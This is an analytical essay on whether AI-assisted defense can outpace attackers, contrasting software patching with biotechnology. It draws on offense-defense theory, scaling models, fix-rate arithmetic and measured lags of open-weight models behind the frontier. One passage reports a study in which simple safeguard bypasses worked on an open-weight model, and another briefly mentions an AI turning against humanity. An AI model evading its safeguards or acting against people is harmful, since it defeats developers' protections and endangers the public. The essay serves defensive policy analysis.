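# Offense-dominant technologies and whether AI-assisted defense can keep pace: software and biotechnology compared

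## What makes a technology favor attack over defense?

The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with the resources a defender needs to prevent it. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain why war between states is more likely under some conditions than others. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to ask whether the companies that hold the strongest AI models can use them to protect everyone else before attackers get models of similar strength.

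Software offers some reason to hope that defense can keep pace. Programs contain vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a machine, and working code that uses such a flaw is called an exploit. A patch changes the program to remove the flaw, but it protects only the people who install it. If the best models find the flaws first, defenders can write and install patches before attackers using weaker models find the same flaws. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) allows for defensive tools of this kind but warns that biotechnology may favor offense so heavily that even a superior model would not be enough. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the same distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent that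 causes disease) spreads by itself, while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations at great speed. He is more hopeful about defense against cyberattacks, provided that defenders invest properly.

Both halves of this claim depend on who has which model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Its developer usually runs it on machines the developer controls and can cut off users who misbehave. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that make the model work) anyone can download, run and modify, so the developer can't take it back. The capability lead is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its arrival in models that attackers can freely use, which is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

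### A ratio of costs

Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the offense-defense balance in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He wrote that the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He divided this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to attack or to wait to be attacked.

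Later writers expressed the question about budgets as a ratio. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, writes it as Y:X, where Y is what an attacker must invest to overcome the defender's investment of X, so a larger ratio favors the defense. He counts Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann among those who use it. Their 1998 article, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?*, belongs to what Blagden calls the broad school. The narrow or "core" school considers only technology, and its rule of thumb is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. The broad school adds geography, the size of the forces, diplomacy, domestic politics and how much one conquest helps fund the next, though its members don't all include the same factors. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) comments on an early version of Glaser and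 Kaufmann's work and says they also wanted to calculate the balance as if both sides made the best possible use of their technology.

An example with invented figures shows how the ratio depends on the attacker's goal. A company has 100 branch offices, each with its own computer system. Breaking into one office costs a thief $5,000, and protecting one well enough to stop him costs the company $2,000. For a single office the ratio is 5:2, which favors the defense. But if the thief wants a customer list that every branch keeps, he needs to break into only one office, for $5,000. The company cannot tell which office he will try, so it has to protect all 100, for $200,000. The ratio is then 1:40, and the contest is heavily offense-dominant. If he instead wants to stop the company from trading, and this requires knocking out 51 offices at once, the attack costs him $255,000. The company can prevent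 it by protecting any 50 offices, for $100,000. The ratio is then about 2.5:1, and the contest is defense-dominant, even though the technology has not changed.

Changing the parties has the same effect. A second company of the same size runs its branches from one central system, so a single $4,000 repair protects all of them, and its ratio against the thief who wants the customer list is 5:4. If a less skilled thief has to hire $50,000 worth of help to steal the same list from the first company, the ratio is 1:4 instead of 1:40. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay that warns against relying mainly on defensive technology, illustrates the point with an invader who may want half or all of a neighbor's territory.

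An attacker weighs the value of an attack as well as its cost. If the customer list sells for $3,000, the thief loses money even at a cost ratio of 1:40. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, therefore compares the value of offensive operations minus their cost with the value of defensive operations minus their cost. Fearon has a similar formula for states, in which A is a state's expected gain or loss from attacking a particular rival, and D is its expected gain or loss from defending against an attack by that rival. Any feature of technology or geography that increases A − D favors the offense. A wide stretch of water between the two states lowers A − D and so favors the defense.

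Putting real numbers into any of these formulas is hard. Blagden reports that critics of the ratio consider it unmeasurable and prefer something they can count, such as the number of attackers lost per defender lost or per unit of territory taken. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, proposes measuring either the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a country with comparable resources or the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. Fearon would look at how wars between roughly equal opponents unfold, taking years of attrition as a sign that defense dominates and a few decisive battles as a sign that offense does. Van Evera also uses "offense dominant" more loosely than the cost ratio would allow. He thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so by the term he means only that conquest is easier than usual. Writers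 who agree on every fact about a weapon can therefore still disagree on whether it is offense-dominant.

### Cheap attacks, harmful attacks and frequent attacks

The yearly harm from a kind of attack is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage when one does. The offense-defense balance bears most directly on the chance of success, since it compares the resources attackers need to raise that chance with the resources defenders need to lower it. People often treat the balance as a measure of all three factors.

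The amount of damage an attack does is the easiest factor to separate from the balance between attack and defense. Amodei writes less about cyberattacks than about biology because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and because the balance "may be more tractable" for them. Only the second reason concerns the balance. An attack on a website may cost almost nothing to mount and a lot to prevent, yet do little harm. An expensive attack that usually fails might still kill a great many people the one time it works.

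Frequency has been a bigger problem for the theory of the offense-defense balance, because the theory began as an explanation of how often wars happen. Van Evera holds that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon checked this against the record of European wars since 1648 and found the opposite for changes in military technology and organization, which matter most here. Between 1648 and 1789, wars were common and bloody, and often dragged on for years without decisive battles, which he takes as a sign that defense was dominant. Between 1815 and 1914, wars were fewer, shorter and more decisive. Fearon's explanation is that a strong offense raises the stakes by making total defeat possible, so a ruler who might lose his capital is more cautious about starting a war. When defense is strong, he can fight over border provinces at little risk to himself.

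Van Evera accepts the logic of this argument but says that very few policymakers in history have treated a strong offense as a reason for caution. The two disagree partly over what the offense-defense balance includes. Van Evera counts diplomacy, so a Britain ready to oppose any aggressor makes the nineteenth century more defense-dominant. Fearon replies that this comes close to saying that states have fewer wars when they act to avoid them. He admits that his own evidence is mixed. States that share a border have fought far more often than distant states, and the major powers have kept the peace since the arrival of nuclear weapons. Distance and nuclear weapons both favor defense, so these facts support the usual theory. One continent's wars are enough to show that nobody can infer the number of attacks from the balance alone, though they cannot settle the dispute.

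The link is looser still for individuals. Fear of losing a capital doesn't restrain a person who has no regime to lose, so what matters is how many people both want to do harm and have the ability. Amodei thinks those two groups have overlapped very little, because someone with the training to release a plague usually has a career and a stable life to protect. He worries that uplift, the increase in a person's ability that comes from using an AI system, could give the skill to people who have only the motive. Even so, he would bet against biological attacks starting the moment they become widely possible. The best objection he knows to his own fears is that the people AI would help most may lack the patience or the inclination. He considers that weak protection, because there are so many people and an attack would take only a few of them.

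### The objection that technology has no balance of its own

The main scholarly objection is that if the ratio changes with the goal and the parties, it may make no sense to call a technology offense-dominant at all. Jonathan Shimshoni argued in 1990 that inventive commanders can nearly always create an advantage for the attack, whatever weapons they have. Slayton similarly considers it misguided to claim, as most scholars and policymakers do, that cyberspace as a whole favors the offense, because the balance can be assessed only for specific skills, organizations and technologies. From the case of Stuxnet, the cyber operation that sabotaged machinery in Iran's nuclear program, she concludes that the offense's advantage shrinks when the target is physical equipment rather than an information network, and that much depends on how capable the organizations on each side are. A policy brief on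 her work from Harvard's Belfer Center acknowledges that the complexity of computer systems tends to make defense more expensive, but adds that an organization's skill in managing complexity can shift the costs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes decades of debate in which scholars appear to lean toward the view that offense has the advantage.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the AI pattern recognition used to detect network intruders can also help intruders avoid detection. They conclude that the same system may be offense-dominant in one area of use and defense-dominant in another, depending on who has access to it and the context in which it is used.

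Fearon replies that Shimshoni conflates a particular state's chance of winning if it attacks, which is a matter of power, with the offense-defense balance, which is the value of attacking compared with the value of defending. He adds that a clever defender can engineer advantages too. His example is the tank, which is usually said to have given the offense an advantage in the 1930s that hardly anyone outside Germany noticed. But analysts in the 1970s and 1980s, when both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had mastered the tank, commonly judged the front between them to be defense-dominant. If they were right, Germany had a lead in using a new weapon in 1940, and the tank itself may never have favored attack.

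A balance can still legitimately be stated in two ways, either for the two sides as they actually behave or for both sides responding as well as they can. Nuclear weapons favor defense when a first strike cannot destroy them, and attack when they sit in bombers on an exposed airfield. Fearon would use the ideal case to judge the technology and the actual deployment to judge a particular confrontation. So the objection rules out slogans such as "cyber favors the offense", but not claims that name the attacker, the goal and the defender, or a comparison of software and biology built from such claims. It helps to say which version is meant, because a flaw with an easy patch that hardly anyone installs is defense-dominant in the ideal case and offense-dominant in practice.

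A company that alone has the best model has a temporary lead, much like Germany's in 1940. Its long-run effect on defense depends on the protections it leaves in place. Defenses that depend on having the better model stop working once attackers get it too, but patches that people have already installed continue to protect them.

### One attacker, or two rivals

Jervis and his successors studied a harder problem than how to stop a lone criminal, because either of two hostile states may attack. There are therefore two offense-defense balances to work out, and each side's choice depends on its guess about the other's. Van Evera illustrates the danger with an example in which a surprise strike turns a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. The strike changes little if attackers need three-to-one to conquer, but it decides the war if they need only 1.5-to-one. In the second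 case, each government knows that the other has made the same calculation, so both may strike out of fear, though neither wanted anything from the other.

A greater offensive advantage does not necessarily make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when the defense has a large advantage, because attack is difficult and a small army is enough to deter it. As the offensive advantage grows, their welfare first falls and then rises.

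When a lone attacker targets society, nobody has to guess which side will move first, and an air filter or a patched server does not frighten him into striking sooner. The contest can be described by one ratio between the attacker's costs and the defender's. Corsi and colleagues partly take this view by treating society as a whole, rather than a pair of opponents, as the party that AI affects. But society has no single budget. Hospitals, software firms and health ministries each pay for their own protection, and much of it works only if others pay as well. Corsi and colleagues observe that using an existing weakness takes less coordination and planning than defending everything, so the defender's side of the ratio has to include the cost of getting many separate organizations to act. Some attackers are also states, which have networks of their own to defend. Amodei notes that states have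 already used AI-led cyberattacks for espionage.

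## Who gains when both sides spend more?

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the ratio of spending an attacker needs to overcome a defense may change as both sides spend more. For example, an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense may need far more or far less than $6 million to overcome a $2 million one. In the two cases they model, a land invasion and a search for software flaws, growth on both sides helps the attacker while spending is low and the defender once spending is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. This matters for AI because a tool that finds flaws cheaply has the same effect as a bigger budget, and attackers and defenders may both have it.

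### Success as a function of two budgets

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from what economists call a contest success function. It takes the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D, and gives the success, S, that the attacker can expect on average:

E[S] = F(A, D)

The investments can be dollars, army divisions or hours of searching. Success can be a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a capital falls, or a quantity, such as the area captured.

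They derive two measures of the balance from this function. "Ratio-for-success" fixes the attacker's goal, finds the smallest A that achieves it, and divides D by that A. A larger result means an easier attack, the opposite of Blagden's Y:X. "Success-from-a-ratio" fixes the ratio between the two budgets, say one to one, and tracks how well the attacker does as both grow. Scaling is offensive when these measures rise with D and defensive when they fall.

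When both sides spend more, the defender might gain, because some defenses work poorly until they are complete. A country that walls off half its border gains little protection, since an invader can go around the end, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

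### Soldiers along a front

In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of N points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which, so the defender does best to spread his force evenly. The attacker does best to send as many troops as will usefully fit to each point, at as many points as he can fill. Defenders fight from cover, so each one cancels out more than one attacker. Any attackers left over at a point break through.

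Garfinkel and Dafoe plot the case of ten points where each defender cancels two attackers. One unit of force is the most that either side can use at a single point. Suppose the two armies are equal:

- With one unit each, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through.
- With two units each, the attacker strikes two points and gets 0.6 through at both, for a total of 1.2.
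- With three units each, the total is again 1.2.
- With four units each, it drops to 0.8.
- With five units each, the defender has half a unit everywhere, which is enough to cancel the full unit that the attacker can bring to any point. Nothing gets through.

The ratio between the armies stayed at one to one, but the attacker's potential numerical advantage at a chosen spot changed. Basil Liddell Hart, the British military writer, had argued in 1960 that a front needs a certain density of troops to hold. A 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same rise and fall. The simple version assumes that all points are alike and that no reinforcements arrive during the battle. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the mechanism still works under reasonable changes to these assumptions.

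They illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so German forces had to cover many beaches. The Allies still took heavy losses, and they were already close to the limit of how many troops they could use, with congestion especially on Sword Beach. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have held every beach where it thought a landing was plausible.

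### Searching for unknown flaws

The software model concerns "zero days", vulnerabilities that the program's developers and users don't know about. The defender here is everyone with an interest in patching the program, taken together. The attacker gains a zero day whenever he finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If the program has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of zero days is:

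E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero days the attacker can expect is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If a program has ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days at one unit of effort each, 2.5 at five units, 0.9 at nine, and none at ten. The other measure also reverses at five units. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs two units of effort against five units of defense and ten against nine. Beyond nine units of defense, no amount of effort is enough.

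At the low end of this curve, where D is small compared with N, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model matches a pessimistic argument that the security researcher Eric Rescorla made in 2005. He argued that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so finding flaws defensively does little to deprive attackers of them. RAND, the American research organization, measured such rediscovery using data on real zero days and their exploits, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say the results support Rescorla without settling the matter. Their model contradicts his conclusion only when defenders can find a large share of all flaws.

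All of this assumes that the defender's spending grows too. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that in much of the economy it does not. Many companies run old software with few security staff, and they have avoided serious harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI lowers the cost of attacking these companies without giving them an immediate reason to spend more. In the ten-flaw formula, if the attacker goes from one unit to ten while the defender stays at one, the expected number of zero days rises from 0.9 to 9, and the defender never reaches the end of the curve that favors it.

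### Where the pattern should appear

Garfinkel and Dafoe trace both results to four conditions, which together are sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- A defender who fully covers one line of attack stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every line of attack.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a line that the defender has covered much less well.
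- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and succeeds to some extent if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can cover everything. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, that each interceptor works 80% of the time, and that half the missiles that get past hit the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten, so the ship fares worse as both sides spend more. Reversing the trend would take something like a solid wall of interceptors, and interceptors packed that densely would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider full coverage more plausible for defensive drones, though far from certain, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

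They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. The condition about covering everything is again the doubtful one, because protection can't be sent to every person the way a patch is sent to computers.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a shorter article for general readers, Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why they focus on increases in the quantity of existing capabilities rather than on new kinds of weapon. Even experts judge new weapons badly, because armies work out the tactics for them by trial and error. Most analysts before 1914 failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire favored defense. It is easier to reason about the effects of having more of an existing capability, and automated tools for finding software flaws are partly an increase of this kind. The security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested that such tools will eventually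 make it feasible to find and patch every vulnerability in a given program. Garfinkel and Dafoe worry about the period before then, when the same tools may help attackers most.

### The fix rate

The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, even if nobody has installed a patch. The fix rate is the share of known weaknesses that the defender closes before an attacker can use them. A simplified example shows how much the fix rate matters.

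The figures that follow are an illustration and do not describe any real system. A program has N = 10 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other, and the defender closes a share f of those it finds. A flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender hasn't both found and fixed it, which has probability q(1 − fq). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is therefore:

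1 − [1 − q(1 − fq)]^N

| Fix rate (f) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 94% | 61% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 61% | 96% | 85% | 68% |
| 50% | 63% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better tools on both sides first raise and then lower the attacker's chance of finding a flaw the defender missed, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The defender is no better off when the tools find 90% of flaws than when they find 10%, and makes a large gain only as that rate rises from 90% to 99%.

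With a fix rate f of 50% or less, the attacker's chance at each flaw never falls as both sides find more. That chance peaks at q = 1/(2f), which is then at or beyond the point where both sides find everything. A defender who knows about nearly every flaw and fixes half of them is worse off than when neither side could find much, because the attacker now knows about the other half.

In the same example, when better tools take both sides from finding a share q of the flaws to finding all of them, the defender ends up safer only if the fix rate is above 1/(1 + q). If both sides start by finding one flaw in ten, that threshold is about 91%. To bring the attacker's chance below 10% when both sides find everything, the defender would have to fix about 99% of the flaws. Many organizations are unlikely to come close. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses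 had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

A flaw should also count as "fixed" only if it stays fixed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which models repeated attacks on a defended system, explicitly assumes that the defender repairs every reported weakness by the next round and that no later change undoes the repair. The paper notes that a detector can identify a failure for which no effective patch exists. A system can also start failing the test for an old flaw again, even though that test is still on file. In the ten-flaw example, both problems lower f.

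### Shared finds, new flaws and unequal tools

The table assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools could have this effect and say that it would favor the defender. With q = 0.5 and a perfect fix rate, the attacker's chance is 94% if the two sides search independently. It falls to 74% if the overlap between their lists of flaws is halfway between chance and complete agreement, and to zero if the lists are identical. With a fix rate of 50%, however, the attacker's chance is 94% even if the lists are identical. Overlap also makes delay more dangerous, since the attacker has probably found any flaw that the defender has found but not yet fixed.

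New flaws also change the result. Suppose both sides find each flaw with probability 0.99 and the defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker's chance of finding a usable flaw is 9.5%. If an update then adds one flaw and the defender hasn't searched the new code, the attacker's chance rises to 99%. If the defender searches every update before releasing it, the risk grows more slowly, but across ten updates with ten flaws each, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one usable flaw. Murphy and Stone add that security fixes can themselves introduce vulnerabilities. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the long-run case for defense holds only if defenders find most flaws and find them faster than new ones appear.

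*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes these arrivals in a model where flaws wait in a queue for repair, and the number of attackers targeting each flaw can grow until it is patched. Discovery and patching are separate bottlenecks in the model. In one scenario, patching capacity improves enough, but discovery cannot keep up with the growing number of attackers. A company that promptly fixes every flaw it knows about can therefore still lose if it doesn't find enough flaws in time.

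The attacker's chance of success changes most when only one side has the better tool. Suppose both sides start at q = 0.1 with a perfect fix rate, which gives the attacker a 61% chance. If only the attacker moves up to 0.9, he is practically certain to succeed. If only the defender moves up, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%, or to 43% if the defender fixes only half of what it finds. But when the attacker later gets the same tool, his chance returns to 61%, because the defender's single search missed one flaw in ten and he can now find most of those. If the defender instead uses its lead to search again, and catches nine in ten of the flaws that the first pass missed, the attacker's chance after he catches up is about 9%.

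Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Oracle's Gambit*, using a more detailed model. An AI company decides when defenders and attackers each get its new AI model, and the two sides then race to patch or exploit a set of software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only a working exploit, and can also get one by comparing the patched program with the old version. Because the attacker has fewer steps, giving both sides the AI model at the same time doesn't help the defender and can hurt. Withholding it from both doesn't help either, but giving the defender early access does.

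Some of the assumptions favor the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got, while others favor the attacker, who cares only about damage and not about his own costs. The estimates of what each generation of AI can do are the weakest part, because they came from a panel of language models rather than from measurements. The direction of the result is more credible than any specific length of head start.

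### One success, or several in a row

In the ten-flaw example, the attacker needs only one usable flaw. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists this as an advantage for the offense, but it also lists the attacker's need to get through all the defenses as an advantage for the defense. Both can apply, depending on how the target is built. Stuxnet used four zero days in Microsoft Windows. If the attacker in the example needs any four usable flaws at once, his chance of success at q = 0.5 with a perfect fix rate drops from 94% to 22%. If both sides find 99% of the flaws and the defender fixes only half, his chance is still 83%.

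Layers of this kind may be the best defense against large numbers of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reports that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can make up for exponential growth in the number of independent attacks. This may be because the effects of layers multiply. If each layer stops nine attacks in ten, three layers let through one in a thousand and six let through one in a million, so three extra layers offset a thousandfold increase in attacks. This works only if the layers fail independently, because an attacker who knows about a flaw shared by two layers can get past both as easily as one.

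### Has the balance ever changed much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that large swings in the balance have been rare in history, although they happen easily in models like these. War deaths per person varied enormously from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords to airstrikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome costs about a millionth of what it once did, and biological attacks have not noticeably increased. Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer and hackers have to protect their own machines, so a technology that makes attack easier gives nobody a lasting advantage. He concludes that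 the burden of proof is on people who expect AI to be different.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that war deaths do not measure the balance, because a worldwide death rate combines every pair of opponents and every goal. It is also unclear whether deaths should rise or fall when the balance shifts, since a strong defense can make each war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. This objection is sound, and Fearon's reading of European history supports it. A flat death rate could therefore hide large changes in both directions.

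O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and he is certain that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago held far less than 1%. A long-run gain for offense could explain this, but so could better roads, larger populations and stronger governments. He also observes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, though he treats this as separate from the offense-defense balance. A reader of his post offered another explanation, that a seventeenth-century war could devastate one country but add little to the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

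O'Keefe's more important point is that a long-run average does not help those who lose in the meantime. A people conquered during a brief period of offensive advantage does not regain its independence when defense recovers the advantage. He is thinking of an AI system that turns against humanity and might not share human weaknesses. If it poisoned the air, for instance, it would be unharmed because it does not breathe.

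Tabarrok's explanation has a similar gap. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai points out that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease is not also a defender. David Manheim adds that if the need to defend oneself explains past calm, biological weapons are a reason to worry more. Another commenter, gwern, notes that a record of deaths cannot reveal feasible weapons that no government has wanted to build, such as nuclear bombs designed to poison a continent.

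The evidence from computing is also weaker than it looks. A steady balance can still favor attackers, and Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, argues that they have had the advantage across the system as a whole for decades. By Tabarrok's own figures, the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy. Some of the stability may therefore depend on defenders' continued spending.

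Steady harm is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If the number of flaws and the effort on both sides all grow tenfold, the attacker gets ten times as many zero days but the same share of all the flaws. The world has written far more software since the 1970s, so the search for flaws may never have come close to finding them all. Tabarrok allows that threshold effects could be "waiting around the corner", and defensive saturation would be one. For decades nobody could find most of the flaws in a large program, so that period is poor evidence about what happens when both sides can.

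## How long do defenders have before weaker models catch up?

Defenders who get a better tool for finding flaws before attackers do can fix most of those flaws in the meantime. The capability lead determines how long they have. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives a simple account of where the lead comes from, and several groups have since measured it, mostly for software.

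### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish a model's performance, a hard score such as its error rate on a test, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the real world. Performance depends heavily on money. A developer who spends i dollars on computing buys f_h(i) operations, and the training method turns those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

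Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the computation required for a standard image-recognition task about every nine months. Training a program to label images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

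These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). They also increase the performance a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the performance effect).

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million when the richest developer first reaches it, and both rates above apply. This is only an illustration, since those rates describe particular chips and one kind of task. At those rates, the cost halves about every six and a half months. A company with $10 million can afford the capability after about 22 months, and a group with $1 million after about 43. But after 22 months the richest developer's $100 million buys what $1 billion would have bought at the start, and that developer may have found further capabilities that nobody else can reach.

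The simple model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns of better methods at the same time. In practice, AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and by 2023 OpenAI published almost nothing about how it had trained its latest model. Both trends widen the gap between the leading developers and the rest, so most dangerous capabilities should appear first in the models of a few large developers. But capabilities can emerge abruptly as performance rises. A developer that doesn't test for them may discover them only after the public has access, leaving defenders less time before weaker models catch up.

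### When the lead protects nobody

A better model helps defenders only while there is room to improve at the task. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, which left later models almost no room to do better. Once the best model reaches a ceiling like this, weaker models catch up. The leading developer can still run many more copies of its model, which is useful for searching a large amount of code. Where extra copies don't help, the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense.

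The lead on a particular model ends as soon as its developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters) or a thief copies them. Pilz, Heim and Brown mention competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

Attackers can also use the frontier model itself through the developer's service, where protection depends on the developer's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and others may still be able to break Claude's safeguards.

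The security firm Hacktron accepts in *php2shell* (2026), its account of a test of five models, that attackers can abuse frontier models, but considers this foolish because the developer can trace the misuse. Hacktron also expects more attacks aimed at distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation violates another assumption of the simple model, that developers have only the capabilities they can pay to train themselves.

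Some capabilities need so little computing that the biggest spenders have no head start. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the same year, required. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they say biological design tools like AlphaFold may be an exception. They also doubt that a better model would be enough for defense in biology, so defenders' lead there may be both shorter and less useful.

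How long defenders stay ahead also depends on the attacker. Their lead is longest against individuals, who must wait until they can afford a capability or someone gives it away. An authoritarian state that trains its own models may be close behind the frontier.

### A test for the lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown call the capability lead the "critical period" for building defenses. For software, defenders finish within it if:

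capability lead > time to find + time to fix + time to deploy

In an invented case, the lead is 26 weeks. The developer needs two weeks to notice what its new model can do and give it to the maintainers of an important program. The maintainers need six weeks to search the code and four more to write and test the patches. Users then install the patches at a steady pace, and after ten weeks 90% have done so. This takes 22 weeks in total, which leaves four weeks before weaker models catch up.

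If the lead is only 17 weeks, or about four months, the patches still come out in week 12, but attackers get an equivalent model five weeks later, when only 45% of users have installed the patches. Defenders find the same flaws as they would with the longer lead, but their fix rate is half as high. In the ten-flaw example, when the fix rate was below 50%, better tools on both sides never reduced the attacker's chance at any given flaw.

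A better model mainly speeds up the search for flaws. If the maintainers could find them all instantly, they would save six weeks and still need 16, so the 17-week lead would leave them one week to spare. Further gains would have to come from faster testing and installation. Some of that may require giving an automated defense access to sensitive networks and the authority to act without waiting for a person. If a vaccine took a year to test and distribute, a six-month lead would be too short however quickly AI designed the vaccine.

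Defenders can gain some time by starting early. In Project Glasswing, for instance, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to a model that it withheld from the public. Attackers also need time to put a new model to use. But each new attack capability requires another round of repairs. If frontier models with new attack skills appear every 17 weeks and each round of repairs takes 22 weeks, maintainers have to start the next round before they finish the last.

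### The measured lead

Researchers usually estimate the lead by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, did this with an index that combines many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

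The rule for catching up is generous. An open-weight model counts as level with an older rival if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the scoring. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why even this may be too short. The first is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, which may make them perform worse. The second reason is that leading companies don't always release their best models. An unreleased model adds to the company's lead, but it helps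 other people defend themselves only if the company gives them access.

Followers have caught up faster than the older efficiency figures suggest. By Epoch's estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the index. If the computation needed for the same performance halves every nine months, an elevenfold reduction should take more than two and a half years. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and tuning to public tests may have raised Kimi's score. The difference could also come from faster progress in training methods or from distillation.

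The most detailed measurement for attacks on software comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. Open-weight models from most of 2025 were six to ten months behind. On 70 short tasks that test particular security skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

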